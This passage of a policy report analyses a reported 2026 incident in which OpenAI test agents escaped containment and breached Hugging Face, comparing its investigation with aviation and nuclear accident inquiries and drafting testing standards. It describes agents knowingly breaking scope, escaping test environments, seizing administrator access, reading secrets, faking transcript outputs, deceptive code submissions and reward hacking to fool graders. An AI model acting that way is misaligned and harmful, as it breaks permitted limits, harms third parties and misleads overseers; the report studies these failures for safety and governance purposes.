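*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups the necessary evidence into activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. It doesn't list decisions by the developer's staff, though these decisions mattered a great deal at OpenAI.

| Evidence | Why it matters | In the Hugging Face breach |
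|---|---|---|
| Action logs | They establish what the agent did and in what order | METR's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them |
| Reasoning records | They help to tell a misunderstood rule from one that the agent recognised and broke | One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue" |
| Exact model version | Two versions of a model can behave differently | An internal research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol the rest |
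| Surrounding software and tools | They determine what the agent could reach | Agents communicated through a service that they all shared |
| Instructions | They establish whether anyone asked for the behaviour | The agents had instructions to use one specified weakness in a target program and nothing else |
| Monitoring alerts | They establish what the developer could have known, and when | A monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the attack |
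| Staff decisions | They establish what people did with that knowledge | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |

The version matters because even a modest update can change how a model behaves. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter users excessively. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Without a log of those changes, an outside investigator wouldn't know which combinations to test.

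Reasoning records are the most revealing item in the table, but investigators can easily trust them too much. Ezell and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions, so an agent's stated reason is a hypothesis to check against what the agent did.

Some of this evidence is private or commercially sensitive. Ezell and colleagues suggest that the developer include the model version, tool details and redacted logs in its first report, and keep the complete records for investigators who request them. But those records may be deleted before investigators make a request. In 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years after a violation of its rules. Under agreements with some customers, it normally kept nothing.

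In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA put "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence" in the same stage of a response as shutting the agent down. The two can conflict, because wiping a compromised machine stops the agent but also destroys the record of what it did. OpenAI handled this well on 5 July, when it took a compromised internal service offline and preserved its storage before building a replacement.

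OpenAI did less well on recovery. The agencies tell developers to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after discovering the compromise. It had repaired the flaw it knew about, but agents reached the internet again by another route within about a day.

Agents can also damage the evidence. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its collection, in which agents had inserted false outputs. All of these were small, obvious tests, but METR could have missed more skilful forgeries. Before OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, the agents had also gained administrator access to the service that carried them. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have altered the messages much, but it couldn't rule this out. Developers should send logs directly to storage that no agent can reach, and take a copy at the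 first serious alert.

### From a timeline to a cause

Investigators usually start by building a chain of events, with the evidence for each link. For each event they ask what made it possible, which gives them a list of contributing factors. For each factor, they then ask whether the incident would still have happened without it.

In this case, several factors were probably necessary, so looking for a single root cause would be a mistake. If the agents had not shared a service, they would have struggled to pool their discoveries. If that service had offered no route to the internet, they would probably have stayed inside the test environment. And if Hugging Face's users had not left working credentials in public, the agents would have needed another way in.

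Ezell and colleagues sort contributing factors into three categories, which fit this incident well:

- **System factors** are fixed parts of the agent, such as its training and the software around the model. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent.
- **Contextual factors** are the task, tools and information that the agent had at the time. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed.
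- **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term doesn't imply that an agent thinks like a person.

The agents' most important cognitive error was believing that an automatic grader would check how they got their answers, which they had concluded after reading a public paper about the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a general way to produce the expected answer to any task. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI didn't check how the agents got their answers, so they could have passed by submitting them. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and broke into Hugging Face partly to learn more about it.

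This classification has no place for the developer's management. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, the aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model, has four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. An AI inquiry should add the last two. For each important decision, investigators would ask who made it, what that person knew at the time and what the company's procedures required. They have to avoid hindsight, because an alert that looks alarming after an incident may have been one of hundreds when it appeared.

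### Testing a suspected cause

Suspecting a cause is much easier than confirming it. OpenAI reports that no model has produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

That is strong evidence that hopeless tasks led agents to join the board, but longer working time could also explain why they joined. Agents work longer on harder tasks, and OpenAI also found that agents with more time to reason were more likely to join. To separate the two explanations, investigators could give one group of agents impossible tasks and another group very hard but possible tasks, with the same time limit. If both groups misbehaved equally often, removing the impossible tasks would not solve the problem.

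OpenAI ran a different counterfactual test after the breach, repeating the hacking test with the instructions and software from its commercial coding product. It found that agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall by more than 99%, which suggests that the stripped-down test setup contributed a great deal to the breach. However, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not name the model it used.

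### Why a replay may come out differently

An AI agent may do something different each time, even with identical instructions, whereas air accident investigators can put the same part under the same load and expect it to break in much the same way.

One reason is that models usually choose each word partly at random. Investigators can reduce this by recording the settings and the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices. Even then, small differences in how the computers do the arithmetic can change a word, and one different word early on can lead the agent to take different actions.

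By the end of July, OpenAI had removed the shared service from its research environment and Hugging Face had replaced stolen credentials, so an agent repeating the same actions would have got different results. The agents also responded to one another, so replaying one alone would leave out the messages from hundreds of others that had influenced what it did.

Investigators have to repeat a test many times and measure how often the behaviour occurs. If an agent misbehaves in three runs out of 1,000, investigators who replay the test 100 times have a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But a developer that launches 20,000 such agents should expect about 60 to misbehave. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in July, and a single agent's discovery could spread to hundreds of others.

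Even a rough replay was impossible for the main model in this case. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking away a model that had just helped to hack another company was sensible, but it prevented the most useful experiments. A joint inquiry should be able to run such a model in a sealed facility. METR has since asked for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

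### Two investigations of the same breach

OpenAI and METR both published their reports on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR worked with Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. As Platformer points out, OpenAI did not have to release so much detail, and it deserves some credit for doing so.

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's review |
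|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | OpenAI, with outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike | OpenAI, which paid no fee but provided about $400,000 of free computing |
| Time | About five weeks | Three researchers, six days on site over three visits |
| Events covered | April to July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the data from 7 July onwards |
| Evidence | OpenAI's own systems and staff, and millions of past model runs | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers |
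| Subject | Security, training, the response and planned fixes | Seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why |
| Control over the text | OpenAI's own | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

The review was only partly independent. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions. Its report opens by stating that, except where marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, and other investigators should include a similar statement. But OpenAI chose the dates, and METR agreed not to assess the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of its drafting decisions. An inquiry with legal powers wouldn't have this concern because it wouldn't need an invitation.

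METR's access improved during the investigation. On its first visit, it had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the gaps, and by the third visit it had nearly all the relevant transcripts from the week of the attack. It revised its report substantially each time. Its account would have been considerably worse if it had published after the first two-day visit.

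The amount of evidence was also a problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that rate, reading 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

METR therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR didn't catch its analysis agents lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed if they had. A joint inquiry could reduce this risk by having people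 read a random sample in full and repeating part of the analysis with an unrelated model. If the developer feared leaks, the inquiry could run an open-weight model on the developer's own computers.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's report includes at least three occasions before the attack when staff saw part of the problem:

- On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
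- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and found that agents were using a shared service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after that service had crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired it and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet recognise the significance of the agents' messages.

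Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents only on 20 July, after another internal alert.

That alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets belonging to OpenAI. A faster way to shut down a test would have helped, and OpenAI says it is building one.

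OpenAI also says its new system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI designed the system after learning what to look for. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and the staff who received an alert on 27 June let the test continue.

Everything known about these warnings comes from OpenAI. The events of 26 May and 19 July fell outside the period METR examined, and the company's response was outside METR's scope. METR saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the shared service on 6 July. Outsiders have therefore checked the organisational causes less than any other part of the story, and a company has more reason to play down that part than any other.

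### Where the two accounts differ

The investigators agree on which models took part, the importance of the message board and the role of impossible tasks. They also agree that the agents mostly tried to deceive automatic graders, and that there is little sign they tried to deceive people. They disagree, or at least give inconsistent accounts, on three other points.

OpenAI describes agents that were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. About 60% seemed to be looking mainly for information about the grader, and about 30% for solutions or records of other attempts. METR had no time to check these labels carefully, and many agents had both aims. The difference still affects the remedy, because hiding the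 solutions more securely would do little to stop agents that were trying to fool the grader.

The disagreement over altered records is more serious. OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given it, and guesses that a grader checking for cheating would have used the same kind of transcript. Both could be right if OpenAI's monitors use a separate record, but neither explains the discrepancy. A joint inquiry could settle it by comparing those 96 transcripts with the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors saw.

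The figures for impossible tasks don't match either. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. OpenAI's figure of 22% covers every task that no model has solved, which should include all the impossible ones. One possible explanation is that OpenAI accepted correct answers without checking how agents obtained them, so some of its "solved" tasks may be impossible to solve as intended.

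Both accounts leave some questions open. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but doesn't know what it was, and OpenAI doesn't mention it. If it was a coincidence, luck may have limited the damage. Neither account explains who approved the restart on 7 July and on what evidence, or whether the agents would have done something worse if the attack had continued.

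### Which causes other developers may share

OpenAI attributes the breach to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Most of these events were not unusual in themselves, though their exact combination was.

| Type | Cause | Who found it | Could it apply to other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Isolated agents shared a service with an indirect route to the internet | Both | Yes. Agents at other companies have also improvised message boards |
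| Technical | The test included impossible tasks | Both | Yes, especially for developers using the same test |
| Technical | OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability | Both | Yes, wherever developers test dangerous abilities this way |
| Technical | Agents had no obvious way to alert a person | METR, from an AI analysis | Probably |
| Training | The model earned rewards for cheating and for probing its surroundings | OpenAI | Probably |
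| Training | Training encouraged persistence and teamwork | OpenAI | Probably, where developers train for the same abilities |
| Organisational | Staff saw warnings but did not connect them | OpenAI | Unclear, because other developers have published less about their decisions |
| Organisational | Testing resumed before OpenAI understood the agents' communication | OpenAI | Unclear, for the same reason |

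OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way the developers did not intend. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

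OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that this kind of cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task had both become more common as training went on. Unauthorised messages between agents had stayed about as frequent but become more serious. OpenAI suspects that the model had learned from legitimate teamwork exercises that cooperating with other agents earns rewards. These trends fit the agents' later behaviour, but nobody has retrained the model without those rewards to see whether the behaviour disappears.

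OpenAI says that reward hacking occurs in all current frontier models, which makes a purely local explanation hard to believe. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Anthropic's visa applications also began with a broken test. An inquiry into either case could usefully ask every frontier developer how often its agents receive tasks they cannot complete, and what the agents do next.

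### How the explanation of Chernobyl changed

The first official explanation of an accident can be badly wrong even when experts endorse it. In August 1986, four months after the Chernobyl explosion, Soviet officials presented their account to an IAEA meeting in Vienna. The IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group relied on that account for its report the following month, INSAG-1. INSAG-1 put most of the blame on the reactor's operators, who had broken rules and disabled safety systems during a test.

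By 1992 the group had much better information, including the findings of a Soviet commission that had re-examined the accident. Its revised report, INSAG-7, shifted the emphasis to the reactor's design. The control rods, which operators insert to shut a reactor down, had a flaw that could briefly increase the power as they went in. The design also made the reactor unstable at low power. INSAG-7 still criticised the operators, but it found that some of the actions described in the earlier report had not broken any rule in force at the time.

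Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had noticed the control-rod problem in 1983, three years before the Chernobyl accident. The designers knew about it but didn't make the necessary changes in time, and Chernobyl's operators didn't understand the danger.

Blaming the operators was convenient for the Soviet authorities, because more than a dozen other reactors of the same type were still running. An AI developer has a similar incentive to blame one strange test or one on-call engineer rather than a training method it uses for all its models. The current account of the Hugging Face breach depends heavily on information OpenAI selected, and nobody outside the company has examined how it trained the main model. OpenAI's explanation may be right, but governments should treat it as provisional.

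Under aviation's Annex 13, the country that led an investigation must reopen it if significant new evidence appears. An AI agreement could include the same duty, but it would also have to require developers to keep the model, its training records and the logs for years. The official explanation of Chernobyl, for example, took six years to correct.

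## Turning findings into a minimum standard

An inquiry's report is not binding, so an inquiry can explain an incident fully and still change nothing. Aviation has a written procedure for turning findings into rules for every country. The procedure is thorough but can be very slow. One rule that followed the loss of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 did not apply until almost 11 years later.

### How an accident report becomes an aviation rule

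Investigators first issue safety recommendations. Under Annex 13, a country that receives one must reply within 90 days, explaining what action it has taken or is considering, or why it will take none. If the weakness lies in the international rules, investigators can address the recommendation to ICAO.

Accident reports are among the sources for new rules in ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A proposal then goes through roughly these steps, most of which Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* describes:

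1. ICAO's secretariat, its Air Navigation Commission and its Council decide whether to work on the topic.
2. Experts from governments and industry draft the text.
3. The Commission, a group of 19 technical experts, reviews the draft and sends it to member states and industry for comment.
4. The Commission revises the text and passes it to the Council, with an assessment of its impact and a plan for putting it into practice.
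5. The Council adopts it by a two-thirds vote. It takes effect unless a majority of member states object by a set date.
6. States change their own rules before the standard starts to apply.

Getting from proposal to adoption typically takes about two years, according to ICAO, which now manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices.

A standard differs from a recommended practice mostly in using "shall" instead of "should". In Annex 13, sending other countries a preliminary report within 30 days of a major accident is a standard, while publishing one is only a recommendation.

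States can depart even from a standard. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that established ICAO, a state that can't or won't comply must notify ICAO of the "difference" between its own rules and the standard. *Making SARPs*, a guide from IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, describes this as the step states take when they are unable to conform. States have 60 days from the adoption of a new or amended standard to notify ICAO, which then tells the other states. States only have to recognise each other's aircraft and pilot certificates if these meet the minimum standards, so other countries may refuse to admit the airlines of a country that falls too far short.

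Letting states opt out of a standard by filing a difference would be much more dangerous for AI than for aviation. Nearly all the world's aircraft would still comply with an aviation standard if Luxembourg filed a difference, but if the United States filed one from a standard on testing AI agents, many of the most capable models would be exempt. Without any way to opt out, though, the United States and China might never sign. A reasonable compromise would be to let a state file a difference for one year at a time, with published reasons, so that it has to defend its position annually.

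### From Flight 370 to aircraft tracking

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 March 2014 | Flight 370 disappears with 239 people on board |
| 1 May 2014 | Malaysia publishes a preliminary report with one recommendation: that ICAO examine a standard for real-time tracking |
| February 2015 | An ICAO conference recommends tracking every 15 minutes. ICAO hopes to start in November 2016 |
| September 2015 | An advisory group recommends waiting until November 2018 |
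| November 2015 | The Council adopts the 15-minute standard |
| 2 March 2016 | The Council adopts a second standard, for aircraft in distress, to cover new large aircraft from 2021 |
| 8 November 2018 | The 15-minute standard starts to apply |
| March 2020 | The Council postpones distress tracking to 2023 |
| July 2022 | The Council postpones it again, to 2025 |
| 1 January 2025 | Distress tracking starts to apply |

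The first standard covers ordinary flights, mainly over oceans and other remote areas. A jet flying at 900 km/h travels 225 km in 15 minutes, which still leaves a huge area to search. The second therefore requires new large aircraft to transmit their location automatically at least once a minute when in distress, which cuts the distance to 15 km.

Nobody knows why Flight 370 disappeared, but ICAO could still write a useful rule because the search had shown how hard it was to find a missing aircraft, whatever the cause. Searchers had faced a similar problem in 2009, when an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic and they needed almost two years to find the main wreckage. In the same way, AI investigators may often not know why a model behaved as it did, but they could still find that nobody was able to stop it quickly.

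The first standard took 20 months to adopt and did not apply until three years later. 50skyshades' *ICAO urges delay in compulsory airliner tracking* reports that the extra two years were meant to give carriers more time. Yet Aviation Today (2018) reported that most major airlines could already meet the requirement by November 2018. This is normal for a minimum standard, which mainly affects firms that would otherwise lag behind.

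Distress tracking took even longer. The Council adopted the standard within two years of the disappearance, but that was less than a fifth of the total time. Aircraft makers then asked for both postponements because they needed longer to certify and install the equipment, according to Avionics. ICAO's own consultations had found that the industry wasn't ready for the 2021 date, according to Aviation Week's *ICAO Postpones Distress Tracking Mandate*. ICAO blamed the second delay on the pandemic. Even moving a date requires a formal amendment, a problem the United States raised with ICAO's Assembly in *Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation*.

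If an AI standard had started from the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 and moved at the same speed, governments would adopt it in March 2028 on the faster timetable, and developers would have to comply from March 2031. On the slower timetable, compliance would start in May 2037. By comparison, about three months passed between Anthropic's decision in April 2026 that its most capable model was too dangerous for general release and its widening of access in July, according to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*.

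Much of the delay in aviation came from manufacturing hardware, but AI developers can often change their software and procedures in days or weeks. The two years of drafting and consultation are harder to avoid, and that alone is too long.

Aviation regulators can issue urgent orders without waiting for the full rule-making procedure, but these orders may not fix the underlying problem. Nine days after the Lion Air crash in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told 737 MAX pilots how to respond to a faulty sensor reading. The directive did not change MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the crash, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed four months later. An AI agreement should allow interim rules within about 90 days of an incident, but they should expire after a year unless the full procedure confirms them.

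### What the nuclear industry did

The IAEA also publishes safety standards, which generally bind states only in projects for which they accept the agency's help. The standards bind the IAEA's own operations too. Many governments copy them into national law, which can make them compulsory there. A separate treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, places broader duties on its members.

The American nuclear industry responded differently after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open, operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made much the same mistake with the same kind of valve, but that reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors had urged it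 to warn its other customers, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams to evaluate each plant, passes on lessons from incidents and checks whether plants have acted on them. The utilities' chief executives learn how their plants compare, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premium.

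INPO is good evidence that an industry can move faster than governments, but it had advantages that AI developers lack. Most utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by helping one another, and all believed that another meltdown anywhere could close every plant in the country. They also had a federal regulator that could shut them down. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and have no such regulator in the United States. INPO also keeps its evaluations confidential, so the public can't easily tell how strict it is. A similar body for AI could pass on lessons in the first few months after an incident, but it would be a poor substitute for a rule that also binds companies that don't join.

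### When one incident justifies a general rule

Most findings should not become standards. An inquiry into one company will turn up plenty of faults that matter only there, and a rule for each would bury everyone in paperwork. Four questions can sort them:

- Does the cause recur, or could it easily?
- Would other developers share it?
- Is there a remedy that an outsider can check?
- What does the remedy cost, compared with the harm it could prevent?

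The table applies them to three findings from the Hugging Face breach.

| Finding | Does it recur? | Do others share it? | Can anyone check a remedy? | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents got out of a test environment, and did so again after a repair | Yes, within days | Yes | Yes, by trying to get out | Some days of delay | Draft a standard |
| Agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed | Yes | Probably | Only partly, since a very hard task can look impossible | Possible loss of useful tests | Recommend more research |
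| Staff did not connect separate warnings | Yes, at OpenAI | Unknown | Partly, from records of who reviewed each alert | Low | Recommend changes at OpenAI and question other developers |

The case for a rule on containment is strong because models at three companies have reached beyond their test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all disclosed such incidents.

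One incident should be enough to justify a minimum standard when the harm is severe and investigators can show that the same weakness exists elsewhere. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's power supply, for example, it would make no sense to wait until the same thing happened at a second hospital.

### From a finding to a clause

OpenAI's restart in July 2026 makes a useful worked example. The recommendation, the replies and the clause below are hypothetical.

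OpenAI repaired a compromised internal service and resumed testing on 7 July, two days after discovering the problem. Agents then escaped by another route and began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July.

After a breach of containment, developers should stop all agent testing until someone independent of the testing team has confirmed that the repair works.

Developers and their governments have 90 days to reply. One company objects that stopping all its tests would also stop those that look for other dangers. Another says it needs to run a few agents to find out what went wrong. The drafters accept both objections. They limit the stop to the affected environment and add an exception for running agents to investigate the incident.

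| Part | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Requirement | If an agent gets out of a test environment, the developer shall stop every agent in that environment. It shall not restart them until people who do not run the tests have tried to get out of the repaired environment, by the known route and by others, and failed |
| Evidence of compliance | The times of the stop and the restart, the testers' report, and a written decision to restart that names the person who took it. The developer shall keep these records for three years |
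| Exception | The developer may run up to ten agents to investigate the breach, with no outside connection and with a person watching |
| Review date | Participating states shall review the clause 12 months after it starts to apply. It lapses after 24 months unless they renew it |

If a developer had three such breaches a year and each check took five days, it would lose 15 days of testing in the affected environment, or about 4% of the year. That delay matters in a race, but it is much less serious than breaking into another company.

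The clause might have prevented the attack, or only delayed it. If the check had taken five days, the agents would have stayed stopped until 10 July. The independent testers might have found the second route, particularly if they had used their own AI agents to look for it. If they had missed it, the attack would probably have happened a few days later. The clause would at least have required someone outside the testing team to check, and left a record of who approved the restart.

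### Prescribing a method or an outcome

Drafters could have written a rule prescribing a specific method, such as "test computers shall have no connection to the internet". An inspector could check compliance in an afternoon. But some tests need a connection, and a developer could obey the rule while its agents escaped through another internal system.

A standard could specify an outcome, such as "no agent under test shall reach an outside system". This rule leaves engineers free to find the best protection and doesn't go out of date when the technology changes. But an inspector may only discover that a developer has violated it after an agent has broken into an outside system.

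ICAO's aircraft tracking standard specified an outcome and let airlines meet the 15-minute requirement with whatever technology and procedures suited them, according to Aviation News Online's *ICAO States Recommend New Flight Tracking Performance Standard* (2015). One drawback of this flexibility was that the early plan let crews without tracking equipment report their position by radio, which ICAO's advisory group warned could distract pilots. The related rule on flight recorders is vaguer than the 15-minute standard. FlightGlobal's *ICAO adopts measures to reduce accident site uncertainty* quotes its requirement that crash data be accessible "in a timely manner", which different regulators could read very differently.

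The draft clause on restarts requires engineers to demonstrate that a test environment is secure before they use it again, but lets them decide how to build it. That seems the best form for most AI rules at the moment. Nobody knows enough about controlling agents to prescribe one technique for everyone, and a promise of good results is of little use if outsiders can only test it by waiting for a disaster. Prescribing a method makes more sense for simple things that every developer can do the same way, such as keeping logs for a set period.

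### Where AI standards are being written

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing to a working standard for frontier developers. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the Code helps companies meet binding duties under the AI Act. The Act encourages the EU's AI Office to have the Code reviewed, particularly as new technical standards emerge, but sets no procedure for updating it with the findings of an inquiry.

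US President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino sets out, they agreed to four layers of protection: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord leaves open whether any of this should later become law.

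Trump called the pact "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The Accord originally had no dates. In December, the administration's AI task force agreed some with the companies, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
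- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to "minimum internal standards", but the published commitments don't set a common level, so six companies could write six different minimums. An auditor could then truthfully report that a company had met its own weak standard.

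In the United States, the task force is the most likely route from an incident to a rule, though only an informal one. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that its first action, a demand that companies report and fix rogue behaviour, followed Anthropic's accidental visa applications. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It has also asked the President's science advisers to report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability". But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

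International standards bodies have made more progress on general AI management than on incidents. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, for managing AI within an organisation, and IEEE 7001, for the transparency of autonomous systems. It also found that incident reporting still lacked a standard classification and systematic procedures in most countries. Members of these bodies can propose new work after an incident, but no one is required to respond to an investigator's recommendation. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, which is a long time in AI development.

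At the UN, the scientific panel assesses evidence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it, but neither can adopt a standard. The General Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

| Forum | Does its output bind anyone? | Formal route for incident findings |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO, for comparison | States must comply or declare a difference | Yes, through safety recommendations |
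| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, under a binding law | None apparent, though the AI Office receives incident reports |
| White House Accord | No | None apparent |
| ISO, IEC and IEEE | Only where a law or contract requires it | None apparent, though members can propose new work |
| UN panel and Dialogue | No | None apparent |

Many national governments have a similar gap. The World Internet Conference group assessed 24 countries and identified improving through post-incident reviews as one of the clearest weaknesses.

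The easiest fix would be for the European Commission to commit to publishing a reply to every safety recommendation within 90 days, since its AI Office already receives the reports and oversees the Code. This wouldn't make the standard international, but other governments could copy a good clause without waiting for a treaty.

### Would early standards do more harm than good?

Critics worry that early standards will entrench bad practice. Nobody has much experience of controlling AI agents, so a rule written now will reflect what a few companies happened to be doing in 2026. Once auditors have built checklists around that rule, a company that finds a better method may have to keep using the old one as well. Even experienced regulators can choose the wrong remedy when they hurry, as they did with the 737 MAX directive.

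The other worry is that large companies will write rules that suit themselves. A $2 million compliance programme takes 0.1% of a $2 billion budget, but 10% of a $20 million one. Large developers also have the staff to sit on drafting committees. Gadinis argues that the EU's AI Act copied the governance system that companies had already built, "almost intact". He sees this as a reason to build on what companies do, but a small competitor might worry that new rules will also follow the large companies' practices.

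Expiry dates answer much of the first objection. If a clause lapses after two years unless governments renew it, its supporters have to show that it still works. Rules that require a demonstration, rather than a particular method, also leave room for better methods. Bad practice can also persist without any standard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had agents get out of tests when there were no rules for how to run those tests.

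The second objection is harder to answer. Limiting the rules to frontier models would spare most small companies, because few can afford to train one, but it wouldn't help a well-funded newcomer competing with the companies that drafted the rules. Gadinis proposes an independent board like the one that sets international accounting standards, whose members work full-time, give up their ties to firms and draw salaries from a foundation they don't control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the accounting board's standards. But the accounting profession founded that board's predecessor in 1973, and it remained an industry club until 2001. An AI board would need to be independent from the start, and someone other than the Accord's six signatories would have to choose its members.

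## Setting the safety tests a model must pass

The draft clause on restarts relies on a simple test, which a repaired environment passes if people try to get out of it and fail. Governments would also want to know whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, or might hack another company to finish a task. Tests for these risks are much harder to design, and two laboratories that test the same model can get different results.

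### What the rule has to fix

A rule that only requires developers to "test for dangerous capabilities" leaves them to decide almost everything about the tests. The table lists six things the rule should specify, with example wording for one danger, cyberattacks.

| Choice | Sample wording | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help | The developer tests something easier |
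| Stage | During training, before staff use, before release and after any major update | Staff use the model for months before anyone tests it |
| Tester | The developer, with an outside laboratory repeating a fifth of the tasks | Nobody checks the developer's score |
| Effort | Safeguards off, a full set of tools and two weeks spent improving the model's performance | A half-hearted test makes the model look harmless |
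| Pass mark | Fixed before testing starts | The developer moves it after seeing the score |
| Consequence | No staff use or release until the safeguards pass a test of their own | A failure changes nothing |

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei proposed mandatory tests for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. This list is a sensible start, though it omits more common harms such as fraud.

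A test just before release comes too late for a model that staff already use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and EU law in mind, applies its risk assessments to released models, but to internal models only in some cases. OpenAI also says it can now improve a model without a major new training run, so a rule has to specify which changes require a new test.

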